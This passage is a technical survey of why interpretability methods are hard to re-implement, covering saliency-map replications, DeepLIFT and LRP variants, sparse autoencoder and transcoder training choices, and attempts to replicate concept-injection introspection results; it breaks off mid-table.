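For the nine ImageNet networks, they loaded the newest default weights from PyTorch. Their numbers differed somewhat from the published ones, which they think probably came from other weights. Software libraries sometimes replace their default weights, so the same line of code can load a different model a few years later.

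The re-implementers also printed a wrong equation. Their formula for the mean contrast, a competing method, sums the gradients of the other classes but doesn't divide by the number of those classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this makes the subtracted term 999 times too large. They later mention the method's tiny scaling factor, so their released code is probably right, and anyone can check it.

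### Which results held

The quantitative pattern held. Following the weighted map raised the target's probability and the accuracy, while following the ordinary gradient mainly raised the logit. This is almost guaranteed because the weighted map has the same sign as the gradient of the probability, and Eriksson and colleagues call the result very expected. It is therefore better evidence that the code works than that the explanations are good.

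The bird experiment is more informative. Both teams kept only the pixels that a map marked as supporting a class, blurred the rest and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. They used only images where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. Linear Approximation, the other method in the table, multiplies each activation by its gradient.

| Map and class | Result from | Before blurring | Ordinary map | Weighted map |
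|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, top class | Wang and Wang | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| GradCAM, second class | Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Linear Approximation, top class | Wang and Wang | 0.710 | 0.753 | 0.820 |
| | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.695 | 0.789 |
| Linear Approximation, second class | Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.450 | 0.749 |
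| | Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.560 | 0.738 |

The weighted map does better than the ordinary map in every row, and its scores differ between the teams by at most 0.031. The teams' scores for the ordinary maps differ more. For Linear Approximation, keeping the supporting pixels raised the top class's share in the original experiment but lowered it in the re-implementation. Eriksson and colleagues blurred equal numbers of pixels for both maps, an option that Wang and Wang discuss in an appendix, so the two experiments differed slightly.

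Wang and Wang reported that ordinary heatmaps contain much more positive area than negative, but in the re-implementation, ordinary GradCAM heatmaps had more negative area in every image shown. Eriksson and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the heatmaps were plotted, which the original paper doesn't describe.

The colour scale used to plot a map can make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. Suppose the values in a map run from −3 to 1. Eriksson and colleagues used a colour scale centred on zero, on which −0.5 is pale blue, meaning evidence against the class. If a programmer instead stretches the scale from the lowest value to the highest, its midpoint is −1 and −0.5 turns red.

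But the plotting may not be the whole explanation. The two teams showed different photographs because the rebuilt classifier no longer gave the original ones a second class above 0.1. The classifiers therefore produced different outputs for individual images, even though their averages were almost identical. Without the original map values, nobody can separate the effect of the classifier from that of the colour scale.

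The method also worked with other explanation methods after some adjustments. For FullGrad, Eriksson and colleagues removed an absolute-value step, got entirely negative maps and had to normalise them. On a vision transformer, a different type of image network, most GradCAM maps were nonsense, but a method based on the network's attention worked better.

### LICO, where the code contradicted the paper

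Partial code does not always make a rebuild easier. In *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* (2024), Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues tried to rebuild LICO, which Lei and colleagues had published in 2023. LICO is a way of training an image classifier that is meant to improve both its accuracy and the heatmaps that other methods later produce from it. It adds two terms to the training loss. A manifold-matching term pushes the similarities among images in a batch to match the similarities among text prompts for their classes. An optimal-transport term matches the network's feature maps to individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt.

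The public repository contained no code at first. The authors uploaded some after Fletcher and colleagues emailed them, but they answered none of the messages sent over more than four weeks. The upload lacked the training loop and the manifold-matching term.

The code also contradicted the paper. It reduced the text encoder's output to one vector per class, whereas the paper describes matching separate tokens. Every feature map is then matched to the same vector, so Fletcher and colleagues concluded that the term had become meaningless. The paper also describes learned context tokens that all classes share, while the code had a separate set for each class.

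The team tried the uploaded optimal-transport term and then wrote its own from the description, but neither produced the published gains. In the main comparison, LICO lowered accuracy slightly on every full dataset, for instance from 93.9% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With only 2,500 training images from the related CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 28.5% to 18.6%, although Lei and colleagues had reported that LICO helps most when data are scarce. The results in this setting were so far below the published ones that the team suspected a step the paper did not describe.

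The equation for LICO's manifold-matching term also looked wrong. It divides all distances between examples by a temperature τ, which LICO learns during training. If τ becomes very large, all examples look equally similar and the term falls to zero without aligning anything. Fletcher and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by fixing τ at 1. Accuracy was 93.4%, against 93.5% with a learned τ, so the apparent flaw does not explain the failure.

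The re-implementers of LICO conclude only that nobody can reproduce it from the existing paper and code, and admit that their version may differ substantially from the original. This conclusion is fair because the results are evidence against the method as described, but Lei and colleagues may have run something else. The re-implementers of the weighted contrast, however, had a mathematical identity to rely on and authors who answered a question.

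### DeepLIFT and its variants

Even a complete description of a method can mislead if the method's name covers several algorithms. DeepLIFT explains how a network's output on an input differs from its output on a neutral reference, such as an all-black image. It gives each input feature a contribution, and the contributions add up to this difference. The preprint *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) now carries a notice that it describes an older version of DeepLIFT. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the newer version, which has two rules for nonlinear steps such as ReLU.

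The Rescale rule multiplies every contribution by the same ratio, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. The RevealCancel rule handles positive and negative changes separately. It measures the effect of each with and without the other, and averages the two results.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Take a = 5 and b = 3, with both references at zero:

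- Under Rescale, the ReLU's input and output both change by 2, so the ratio is 1. The contributions to the ReLU are 5 from a and −3 from b. Subtracting them from the direct contribution of a leaves 5 − 5 = 0 for a and 3 for b.
- Under RevealCancel, the positive change of 5 adds 5 to the ReLU's output on its own and 2 once the negative change is present, an average of 3.5. The negative change adds 0 on its own and −3 once the positive change is present, an average of −1.5. This leaves 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 for a and 1.5 for b.

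Both sets of contributions add up to 3, the correct output, so checking the total cannot reveal which rule a program uses.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that one can compute the Rescale version with ordinary backpropagation by replacing the derivative of each nonlinear function with the Rescale ratio, which takes only a few lines in a standard library. They described Rescale as the rule of the original formulation and left out RevealCancel. The widely used library Captum followed them, and according to its documentation, its *DeepLift* supports only Rescale.

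The Kundaje lab responded in the documentation of *DeepLIFT*, the method's official implementation. They agree that DeepExplain, Ancona and colleagues' software, is identical to DeepLIFT with Rescale on the simple networks in their own paper. But they point out that it lacks RevealCancel, which is hard to implement by replacing derivatives.

The omission can affect a comparison. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues got their best results with RevealCancel, and the results got worse when they used Rescale on various layers. On simulated DNA, a mixture of the two rules reduced noise. A benchmark that runs Captum's DeepLIFT on digits therefore tests a weaker version than the one they proposed.

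The implementations also disagree when a network multiplies two of its internal values, as many language networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which outputs 4 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and 0 at the all-zero reference. Their formulation of DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication. The ratio for the first ReLU is 2/3, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4. The ratio for the second is 1, so x₂ gets 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The total is 8, twice the change in output that DeepLIFT is meant to divide between the inputs.

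Ancona and colleagues advise against using their formulation on networks that multiply activations together. kundajelab recommends DeepSHAP, which is also derived from DeepLIFT, because its rule for multiplication preserves the total attribution. A third version, by Poerner and colleagues, assigns all the attribution to one of the two factors. DeepExplain's results may also differ slightly from the original's, according to its documentation, copied on ecosyste.ms. If a results table calls all of these versions "DeepLIFT", readers can't tell which one was used.

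### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules that work backwards from the output score, dividing each unit's "relevance" among the units that feed into it. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 2. The ε-rule divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions, so the inputs receive 3 and −1 (ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero). The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs receive 4 and −2.

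*Feature salience* (2026) reports its rules properly. It names the ε-rule from Captum 0.7.0 and the αβ-rule from another library, Zennit, and gives the values of α and β. Stating one rule may still not be enough, because Zennit lets users assign different rules to different layers (*Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, 2021).

The formula for a single rule can also be misprinted. In their main text, Ancona and colleagues write the ε-rule with a unit's bias (a learned constant) inside the sum over its inputs, so the bias is added once per input. The proof in their appendix adds it only once. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 5, a bias of 1 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1. The main-text formula divides by (3 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 6 and gives the inputs relevances of 2.5 and 0.83. The appendix version divides by 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and gives 3 and 1. Only the appendix version fits their result that the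 ε-rule equals the gradient times the input in networks whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) explains that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for two networks that always produce the same outputs. Someone who rebuilds a network from different layers may therefore get different attributions even if their attribution code is correct.

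That paper's own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this problem in theory. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Yet Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, got very different results from two implementations, one based on Captum and one on Zennit. They ran both on the same network with a zero baseline and 50 steps. Across 443 heart recordings, the two rankings of the inputs had an average correlation of −0.14, and the correlation was below 0.5 for every recording. Four other methods gave identical results in the frameworks compared.

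Peter and colleagues do not identify the cause. It is probably not the number of steps, because both programs used 50, and Shrikumar and colleagues had found little difference between 5 and 10 steps on handwritten digits. A possible cause is a wrapper around one of the libraries, which might compute attributions for a different output score or process the map afterwards. Only the Zennit version highlighted the heartbeat pattern that doctors look for, but that doesn't prove it correct, because the network may have relied on something else.

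### Six kinds of fault

The faults in these cases differ mainly in what the person rebuilding the method notices and in what would resolve the problem.

| Fault | Example | What the rebuilder notices | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted setting | The batch-normalized variant of VGG-16 | A gap, if they know the options | Configuration file or the authors |
| Misreported setting | ε printed as 0.001 instead of 0.003 | Nothing, until the results have the wrong size | The code actually run, its logs or the authors |
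| Wrong equation | The map computed at x instead of xₙ | Sometimes a conflict with the rest of the paper | A derivation or a small example worked by hand |
| Unstated post-processing | The colour scale of the heatmaps | Scores agree but pictures don't | Plotting code or the raw map values |
| Changed dependency | New default weights in PyTorch | Small differences, even in the model's own accuracy | Exact versions of software and weights |
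| Ambiguous name | "DeepLIFT" without RevealCancel | Two libraries disagree | The rule, library and version |

Misreported settings probably waste the most time, because someone re-implementing the method has no reason to doubt the printed value. Omitted settings are easier to spot but can be far more numerous, especially in methods that need training, such as sparse autoencoders. LICO does not fit neatly into one row because its paper and code differ. At least one of them doesn't match the original experiments, and outsiders can't tell which.

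Several faults can also occur together. In the bird experiment, the fine-tuned weights, the blurring procedure and the choice of photographs may all have differed from the original. Changing one at a time and rerunning the experiment would show how much each matters. Eriksson and colleagues did this for ε by publishing results at both values.

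## Unstated training choices in sparse dictionary methods

Two correct programs for a gradient map give the same map once their programmers agree on a few conventions, but two correct SAE programs can still produce different dictionaries. An SAE's features come from a long optimisation, and the result depends on the data, the starting values, the schedules for the learning rate and the sparsity penalty, and how the programmer handles dead features. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead features alone seemed to vary with the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps, the optimizer and how many tokens came from the same text.

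They also explain that they added their modifications to the standard autoencoder at different times and that the modifications can interact. They therefore support each one with intuition and anecdotal evidence rather than rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). Someone who can't copy every step has little evidence about which steps to drop.

### Nanda's sparse autoencoder

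*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) gives the settings used in the early SAE replication. The table compares them with those of the run that Bricken and colleagues analysed in most detail.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the subject model's MLP layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Subject model's training data | 100 billion tokens from the Pile | 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code |
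| Dictionary features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activation vectors used for training | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Dead features | 4% | None |
| Ultra-low-frequency features | 7% | About 60% |

Both dictionaries have eight features per neuron. The core result held. Of the first eight ordinary features Nanda looked at, six seemed interpretable, though he did not study this rigorously. The obvious discrepancy is in the last row. Nanda counted a feature as ultra-low-frequency if it was active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These features were not interpretable, and removing them left about 6,600 of the 16,384 features but lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

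Nanda suspected that his resampling was at fault. Bricken and colleagues' procedure points each dead feature at an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, whereas Nanda gave the feature new random weights, which they had reported works less well. He also reset rare features, defined as those that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. After about 1.6 billion tokens, many of these had drifted just above the cut-off, so his code stopped resetting them.

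Training length is another possible cause. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training leaves more of the ultra-low-frequency features dead, and Nanda's run had about half as many steps as theirs. Some of his rare features might have died with more training. The two setups also differed in many other ways, so one run isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The rare features' encoder vectors also nearly all pointed in the same direction, and the same direction appeared in a second autoencoder with a different random seed. Nanda guessed that it reflected something real about the language model. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposes instead that it was a side effect of the SAE's design. This version of the SAE subtracts a learned offset from the activations before encoding them, so neurons that are only ever weakly active give the encoder a nearly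 constant input. Encoder weights on that input can push a feature's activation towards zero, and training produced such weights for all the features that never became useful. Both autoencoders had the same design, so the agreement between seeds could not rule out this explanation.

### The decoder-norm bug

Nanda also reported a bug in how he kept the dictionary's columns at length one. Bricken and colleagues had at first reset every column to length one after each training step, but then found it slightly better to remove the part of the gradient that points along the column before taking the step. Nanda removed that part but did not also reset the length. The wording of Bricken and colleagues' paper may have encouraged this, because it presents the removal as done "instead" of the reset, although its formulas still require columns of length one.

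Removing the parallel part does not keep the length fixed, because a step at right angles to a vector makes the vector longer. For a column d and a perpendicular step u, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖d + u‖² = ‖d‖² + ‖u‖²

Suppose, with invented figures, that a column starts at length 1 and every step is 0.01 long. Each step adds 0.0001 to the squared length. After 10,000 steps the squared length is 2, so the length is √2, or about 1.41. The feature contributes its activation f times its column to the reconstruction. With the longer column, it needs an activation of only f/1.41, or about 0.71f, to contribute as much as before. The sparsity penalty is λ times the activation, so the penalty for the same reconstruction falls to about 0.71 of its original value.

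If every column grew equally, the effect would be the same as lowering λ, and the programmer could compensate by raising λ. But a column receives a gradient only when its feature is active, so common features probably grow more than rare ones and get a larger discount. Nanda found that the final lengths carried some real signal and warned that the bug might have affected his other results. The bug may have contributed to the large group of rare features, but he reports no corrected run that would show whether it did. His run took about 490,000 steps of unstated length, and the optimizer rescales gradients, so its steps need not be exactly perpendicular. The example therefore can't be used to estimate how large the discount was in his run.

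Anthropic later changed the loss in a way that makes this bug harmless. The April issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024) lets the columns have any length and includes that length in the penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

In the example, the activation falls to 0.71 and the length rises to 1.41, but their product is still 1, so the penalty no longer falls. Anthropic considered this the most important change to its training since the 2023 paper.

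### A recipe that kept changing

Anyone who rebuilt the SAE in early 2024 also had to choose a version. In January, Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term that gives dead features a training signal. Rajamanoharan (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, re-implemented it at Google DeepMind and found that it typically did worse than resampling. Differentiating the loss showed a likely reason, which was that each dead feature received a larger gradient when there were fewer of them, so a single dead feature in a wide SAE could get a gradient orders of magnitude too large. Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of dead features made ghost grads competitive with resampling.

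Anthropic found a bug in its own version. The code had treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and fixing this made the training loss worse. In Rajamanoharan's experiments, treating all features as dead at first also helped with the original loss, but made no difference after the rescaling. Rajamanoharan conjectures that the bug had helped by making the push on each feature smaller. If so, the original worked partly because of a bug that Anthropic could not have described, because it did not know about it, and that only the code would have contained.

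The March 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates* reports that several of Anthropic's earlier improvements no longer helped after other changes and bug fixes. By April, Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training. In February 2024, it had set aside a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for strong activations, because the penalty made features much harder to interpret. But by January 2025, a tanh penalty was part of the standard recipe, alongside a different activation function. A test of a component in one version of the method is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

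The January 2025 recipe, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), is unusually complete. It uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the feature learns. The text gives starting values, schedules and nearly every constant, but no code, and some details would still trip up a careful programmer:

- The first version gave the range of the decoder's starting weights as ±1/n, where n is the number of inputs. A correction changed this to ±1/√n. For 2,500 inputs, the uncorrected weights are 50 times too small.
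- One passage puts the sparsity coefficient at around 10, and a later one calls 20 a reasonable default.
- A "pre-activation loss" is meant to help inactive features recover. The printed formula uses the feature's value after JumpReLU, which is zero for every inactive feature. Taken literally, it would lower the feature's threshold and shrink its decoder vector but send no signal to the encoder. The name suggests that Anthropic used the value before JumpReLU.

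*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* (2025) reports that this recipe came without sample code, benchmarks or theoretical justification, and that the community "basically shrugged and ignored it". When the post's author eventually tried the recipe, it trained easily. The open JumpReLU code already in use had needed about two billion tokens, and often looked broken for the first billion or so. The recipe is now available in SAELens, an open-source SAE library. The author's results show that the re-implementation trains well, but not that it learns the features Anthropic's own code would learn.

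### The 2024 crosscoder

A crosscoder compares a base model with its chat-tuned version by learning a single set of features that reconstructs the two models' joined activation vectors on the same text. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each model. A feature is shared if both of its decoder vectors are long, and specific to one model if only that model's vector is long.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) re-implemented the crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Kissane and colleagues used Anthropic's April 2024 SAE recipe and trained 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chat transcripts.

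The main result held, with the features forming three clusters: shared, base-specific and chat-specific. Most shared features also had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, as in Anthropic's work. But about 225 features were chat-specific and only about 60 were base-specific, and the team did not know whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their crosscoder training. Later research found that some apparently model-specific features are artifacts of crosscoder training.

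These two groups make up less than 2% of the dictionary, so a modest change in training could alter their ratio. Several choices might have affected it. Kissane and colleagues did not know what data Anthropic had used. They took the learning rate, sparsity coefficient and other settings from their experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically. Nanda, who supplied the code they adapted, had found that a related kind of crosscoder was quite sensitive to the decoder's initial length, and Kissane and colleagues suggest tuning that length more carefully.

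The crosscoder's chat data used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both models, because Gemma's official chat format often broke the base model. Some chat-specific features may respond mainly to the special control tokens in the official format, and this crosscoder could not have learned them.

On average, 81 features were active at a time (L0), and the reconstruction explained 77.9% of the variance in the base model's activations and 77.6% in the chat model's. Kissane and colleagues had no other public crosscoder to compare these numbers with, so they relied on their experience with SAEs to judge the result good enough to use. They also report that the crosscoder recovered 95% of each model's prediction performance, relative to setting the activations to zero. This baseline makes the result look better than it is, because zeroing the activations at that point destroys nearly everything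 the model has computed so far. Rajamanoharan does not consider the measure very useful for deep models.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The computing power needed for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) became as much of an obstacle as missing details. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, both closed Anthropic models. They used the CLTs' features to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They published the equations, training advice, pseudocode for simplifying the graphs and the code for displaying them, but not the training code.

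The output of MLP layer ℓ is rebuilt from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} f_k

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a separate decoder matrix D for every pair of layers with k ≤ ℓ, which makes L(L + 1)/2 matrices for a model with L layers. A per-layer transcoder (PLT), whose features predict only their own layer's output, needs L. With 16 layers, the CLT needs 136 matrices and the PLT needs 16. With 32 layers, the CLT needs 528. Its memory use therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

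Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and activation vectors of 2,048 numbers. With 65,536 features per layer, the decoders alone contain about 18 billion parameters, compared with about one billion in the model they are meant to explain. Adam, the usual optimizer, stores two more numbers for each parameter. At full 32-bit precision, these extra numbers for the encoders and decoders take up about 160 GB, twice the memory of an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI processor.

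The training data also need a lot of storage. In a joint report from 2025, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode describe their attempts to rebuild and extend the method. They report that storing the activations of a Llama model of this size for one billion tokens takes more than 130 TB. Each token takes about 131 KB, because the model has 16 layers, each with an input and an output vector of 2,048 numbers, stored at two bytes per number.

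The graph-drawing half of the method was much easier to rebuild because, as with an attribution method, it requires no further training once the transcoder's weights are fixed. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) wrote an open library for it, *circuit-tracer*, when no public implementation existed. The library supports models of up to 14 billion parameters. EleutherAI released a second implementation, Attribute, around the same time. Attribute is the more independent test of the method's description, because Hanna and colleagues worked through an Anthropic fellowship and two of their co-authors had helped to create the original method.

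circuit-tracer does not train transcoders. Hanna and colleagues left this out because training is expensive and other libraries already offered it. Their first release used PLTs, including some that Google DeepMind had already trained, and support for CLTs came later. Lindsey and colleagues report that these tools, along with Goodfire's internal version, reproduced many of the original findings, though reconstruction errors often take up so much of a graph that they hide the important steps.

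### Hyperparameters that interact

Training a CLT with JumpReLU requires careful tuning because the settings affect one another. The sparsity penalty for one feature is λ tanh(c‖d‖f), where ‖d‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues found that λ, c and the learning rate all affect L0, and that a bad combination can leave many features dead.

Tuning λ alone is not enough, as comparing λ = 10 and c = 4 with λ = 20 and c = 2 shows. The penalty on a weak activation, with ‖d‖f = 0.01, is 0.40 under both settings, but the penalty on a strong one, with ‖d‖f = 1, is 10.0 under the first and 19.3 under the second. A re-implementer who knows λ but not c could therefore match the published L0 and still have trained a different dictionary.

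Researchers often treat a low number of dead features as a sign of healthy training, and the pre-activation loss from the January 2025 recipe reduces that number. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that the loss can keep features active without making them contribute anything meaningful, so having fewer dead features may not mean the dictionary is better. Nanda's SAE was trained without this loss and had no dead features, yet most of its dictionary was useless.

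Even the definition of ‖d‖ matters. If a feature writes to four layers with a decoder vector of length 1 for each, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2, but the separate lengths add up to 4. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that using the concatenated length adds little penalty for writing to extra layers, so early features take over work that the model actually does in later layers. In CLTs trained on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while PLTs trained in a matched setup showed no such pattern.

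This may not be the whole explanation. One commenter on the post tried adding the separate lengths while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. But the change widened the range of decoder lengths, which made c harder to set.

### Which substitutions changed the results

The joint report tests several designs that are simpler or need less compute, mostly on GPT-2. It evaluates them mainly by the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph can trace to the input words rather than to reconstruction errors.

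| Substitution | Reason for trying it | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or TopK instead of JumpReLU | TopK needs less tuning | Similar, with a slight advantage for JumpReLU in CLTs |
| PLTs instead of CLTs | Much less memory | Worse, but not dramatically |
| PLTs with a direct linear connection from input to output | Might capture some of a CLT's benefit cheaply | Lower reconstruction error, but generally no better replacement score on GPT-2 |
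| CLTs that share decoder weights ("incremental") | Less memory and computation | Similar to PLTs of equal size; similar to CLTs if they also have the linear connection |
| Further training on the language model's predictions | Might preserve more of the relevant computation | Closer predictions, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705 |
| No shuffling of the training data | Avoids storing activations | Little effect on the final result, but less stable training |

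TopK keeps only the K most active features, so the programmer sets L0 directly without having to find the right penalty. On this evidence it is a reasonable substitute for JumpReLU, though it also tends to leave many features dead, which needs a remedy.

The result for shuffling contradicts the original paper. Ameisen and colleagues mix tokens from different texts before training and say that leaving this out makes performance significantly worse. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that shuffling may matter less when batches are large enough, which could reconcile the two findings. A common compromise is a rolling buffer, which holds a million or more tokens in memory. The program draws random batches from the buffer and refills it as it runs low. Nanda had already used one for his SAE because he lacked the storage space for two billion tokens. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that a partial shuffle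 would work as well as a full one.

Replacing CLTs with PLTs has the most serious consequences, even though the scores differ only moderately. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* compares graphs from a public CLT and from Google DeepMind's PLTs on Gemma 2 2B. Features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the output in the CLT graphs, whereas all layers contributed about equally in the PLT graphs. A researcher would therefore draw different conclusions about where in the model the computation happens. The architecture may not be the only cause of this difference, because the two sets of transcoders came from different teams.

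PLTs are not necessarily worse here. The post also describes a small hand-built network that computes its answer in two steps. A CLT reproduced the network's outputs perfectly using only first-layer features, so it missed the second step. A researcher who switches to PLTs to save memory may therefore get a worse replacement score but a more accurate account of the steps. A difference from the original graphs would not necessarily mean that the code is wrong.

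### Training libraries and the cost of finding out

By 2026 several open libraries could train CLTs, but they resolved the open questions differently. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) follows Anthropic's recommendations fairly closely. EleutherAI's library, clt-training, avoids the storage problem by computing activations as needed. In a third, *decode clt*, the recommended method is to train with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch, and then convert the result to JumpReLU.

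| Training code | Sparsity rule | Handling of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal code | JumpReLU with a tanh penalty | Stored and fully shuffled |
| CLT-Forge | JumpReLU; TopK also available | Compressed on disk, or computed when needed |
| clt-training | TopK | Computed when needed, not shuffled |
| decode clt | BatchTopK, then JumpReLU | Saved locally or streamed from a server |

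A paper that says only that it "trained a CLT" could therefore have used any of several procedures. CLT-Forge's compression of stored activations is another choice that a paper might leave unstated. It shrinks the activations for a 300-million-token run from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, but rounding the numbers to eight bits introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

Draye and colleagues say that their library, CLT-Forge, reproduces the behaviour of closed-source CLTs, with a replacement score of about 0.8. The works they cite are later replications and applications, not the original Anthropic paper, and some share authors with that paper or with CLT-Forge. The agreement suggests that the re-implementations resemble one another, which is weaker evidence that they reproduce the original method than a direct match with the original would be.

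The CLT-Forge example run, on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer, took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours. Assuming that processors run at 50% efficiency, Ameisen and colleagues had estimated 210 processor-hours for a CLT with two million features on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 for one with five million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. By the same calculation, one pass over the data in the CLT-Forge run should have taken only about 20 processor-hours. The run may have gone over the data more than once, but much of the gap probably comes from loading data and coordinating processors, engineering that a description of the mathematics mostly leaves out.

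The compute needed for training limits how thoroughly anyone can test the choices a paper leaves unstated. If a paper leaves five choices open, with two plausible options for each, trying every combination takes 32 runs. With an SAE like Nanda's, which trained in 12 hours on one graphics card, those runs would take 16 days on the same card. With the CLT from the CLT-Forge example, they would take more than three weeks on a machine with eight H100s. Testing the choices on a smaller model takes less compute, but the results may not carry over to a larger one. In the joint report, PLTs with the extra linear connection were no better than ordinary PLTs on GPT-2 but seemed to have some advantage on a one-billion-parameter Llama.

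## When the original model is also closed

Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company sells access to Claude but keeps the weights private, and nobody can read or change a model's activations without them. Outsiders therefore could not have repeated the experiment even with an exact copy of Anthropic's training code. Anyone who re-implements such a method has to use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and so changes both the subject model and the code at the same time.

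If the rebuilt experiment fails, there are at least three possible explanations. The new code may be faulty, the two models may really differ, or the original claim may be wrong. Some extra experiments help to tell these apart:

| Extra experiment | If the new code is faulty | If the models differ | If the original claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control: run the new code on a case with a known answer | Fails | Works | Works |
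| Run the new code on a second open model | Fails | May work | Fails |
| The original authors run the new code on their model | Fails | Works | Fails |

If a positive control fails, the code is faulty. If the original authors run the same code on their model and it works, the models differ. Together, these two tests can identify why the replication failed. Trying a second open model helps mainly if the experiment works there. Another failure would fit every explanation, because the second model may also differ from the original.

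The last column assumes that the original result came from a mistake such as a bug. If the effect is real but the authors misunderstood it, correct code will reproduce it, and only better controls can expose the misunderstanding. Doubts about both mistakes and misinterpretation have come up over concept injection.

### Concept injection in Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests whether a model can report a change that an experimenter has made to its activations. To get a vector v for a word's concept, Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added α·v, where α is the injection strength, to the activations at one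 layer from just before the question until the end of the answer.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the concept from its own output, such as repeated mentions of bread. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% figure is a best case because Lindsey tried many layers and strengths and picked the best.

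### The null result on Llama-3.1-405B

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 post, describes an attempted replication on one of the largest open models. The author tested two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126 and at five strengths, with the weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory. There were two versions of the prompt and 20 trials for each combination, for a total of 400 trials. None met the criteria for introspection, and none of the 80 control trials gave a false positive.

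At strengths below about 11, the model wrote coherent text but did not mention the concept, while at higher strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. A finer search over strengths and a check of layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing. The author tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), at the scale of its largest models.

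The experiment's main weakness is that the settings may have been wrong for Llama. The number of trials is a smaller problem. If Llama had a 20% success rate in one combination of concept, strength and prompt, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a success rate like Claude's for these two concepts at these settings.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model much more widely:

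| | Null result | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
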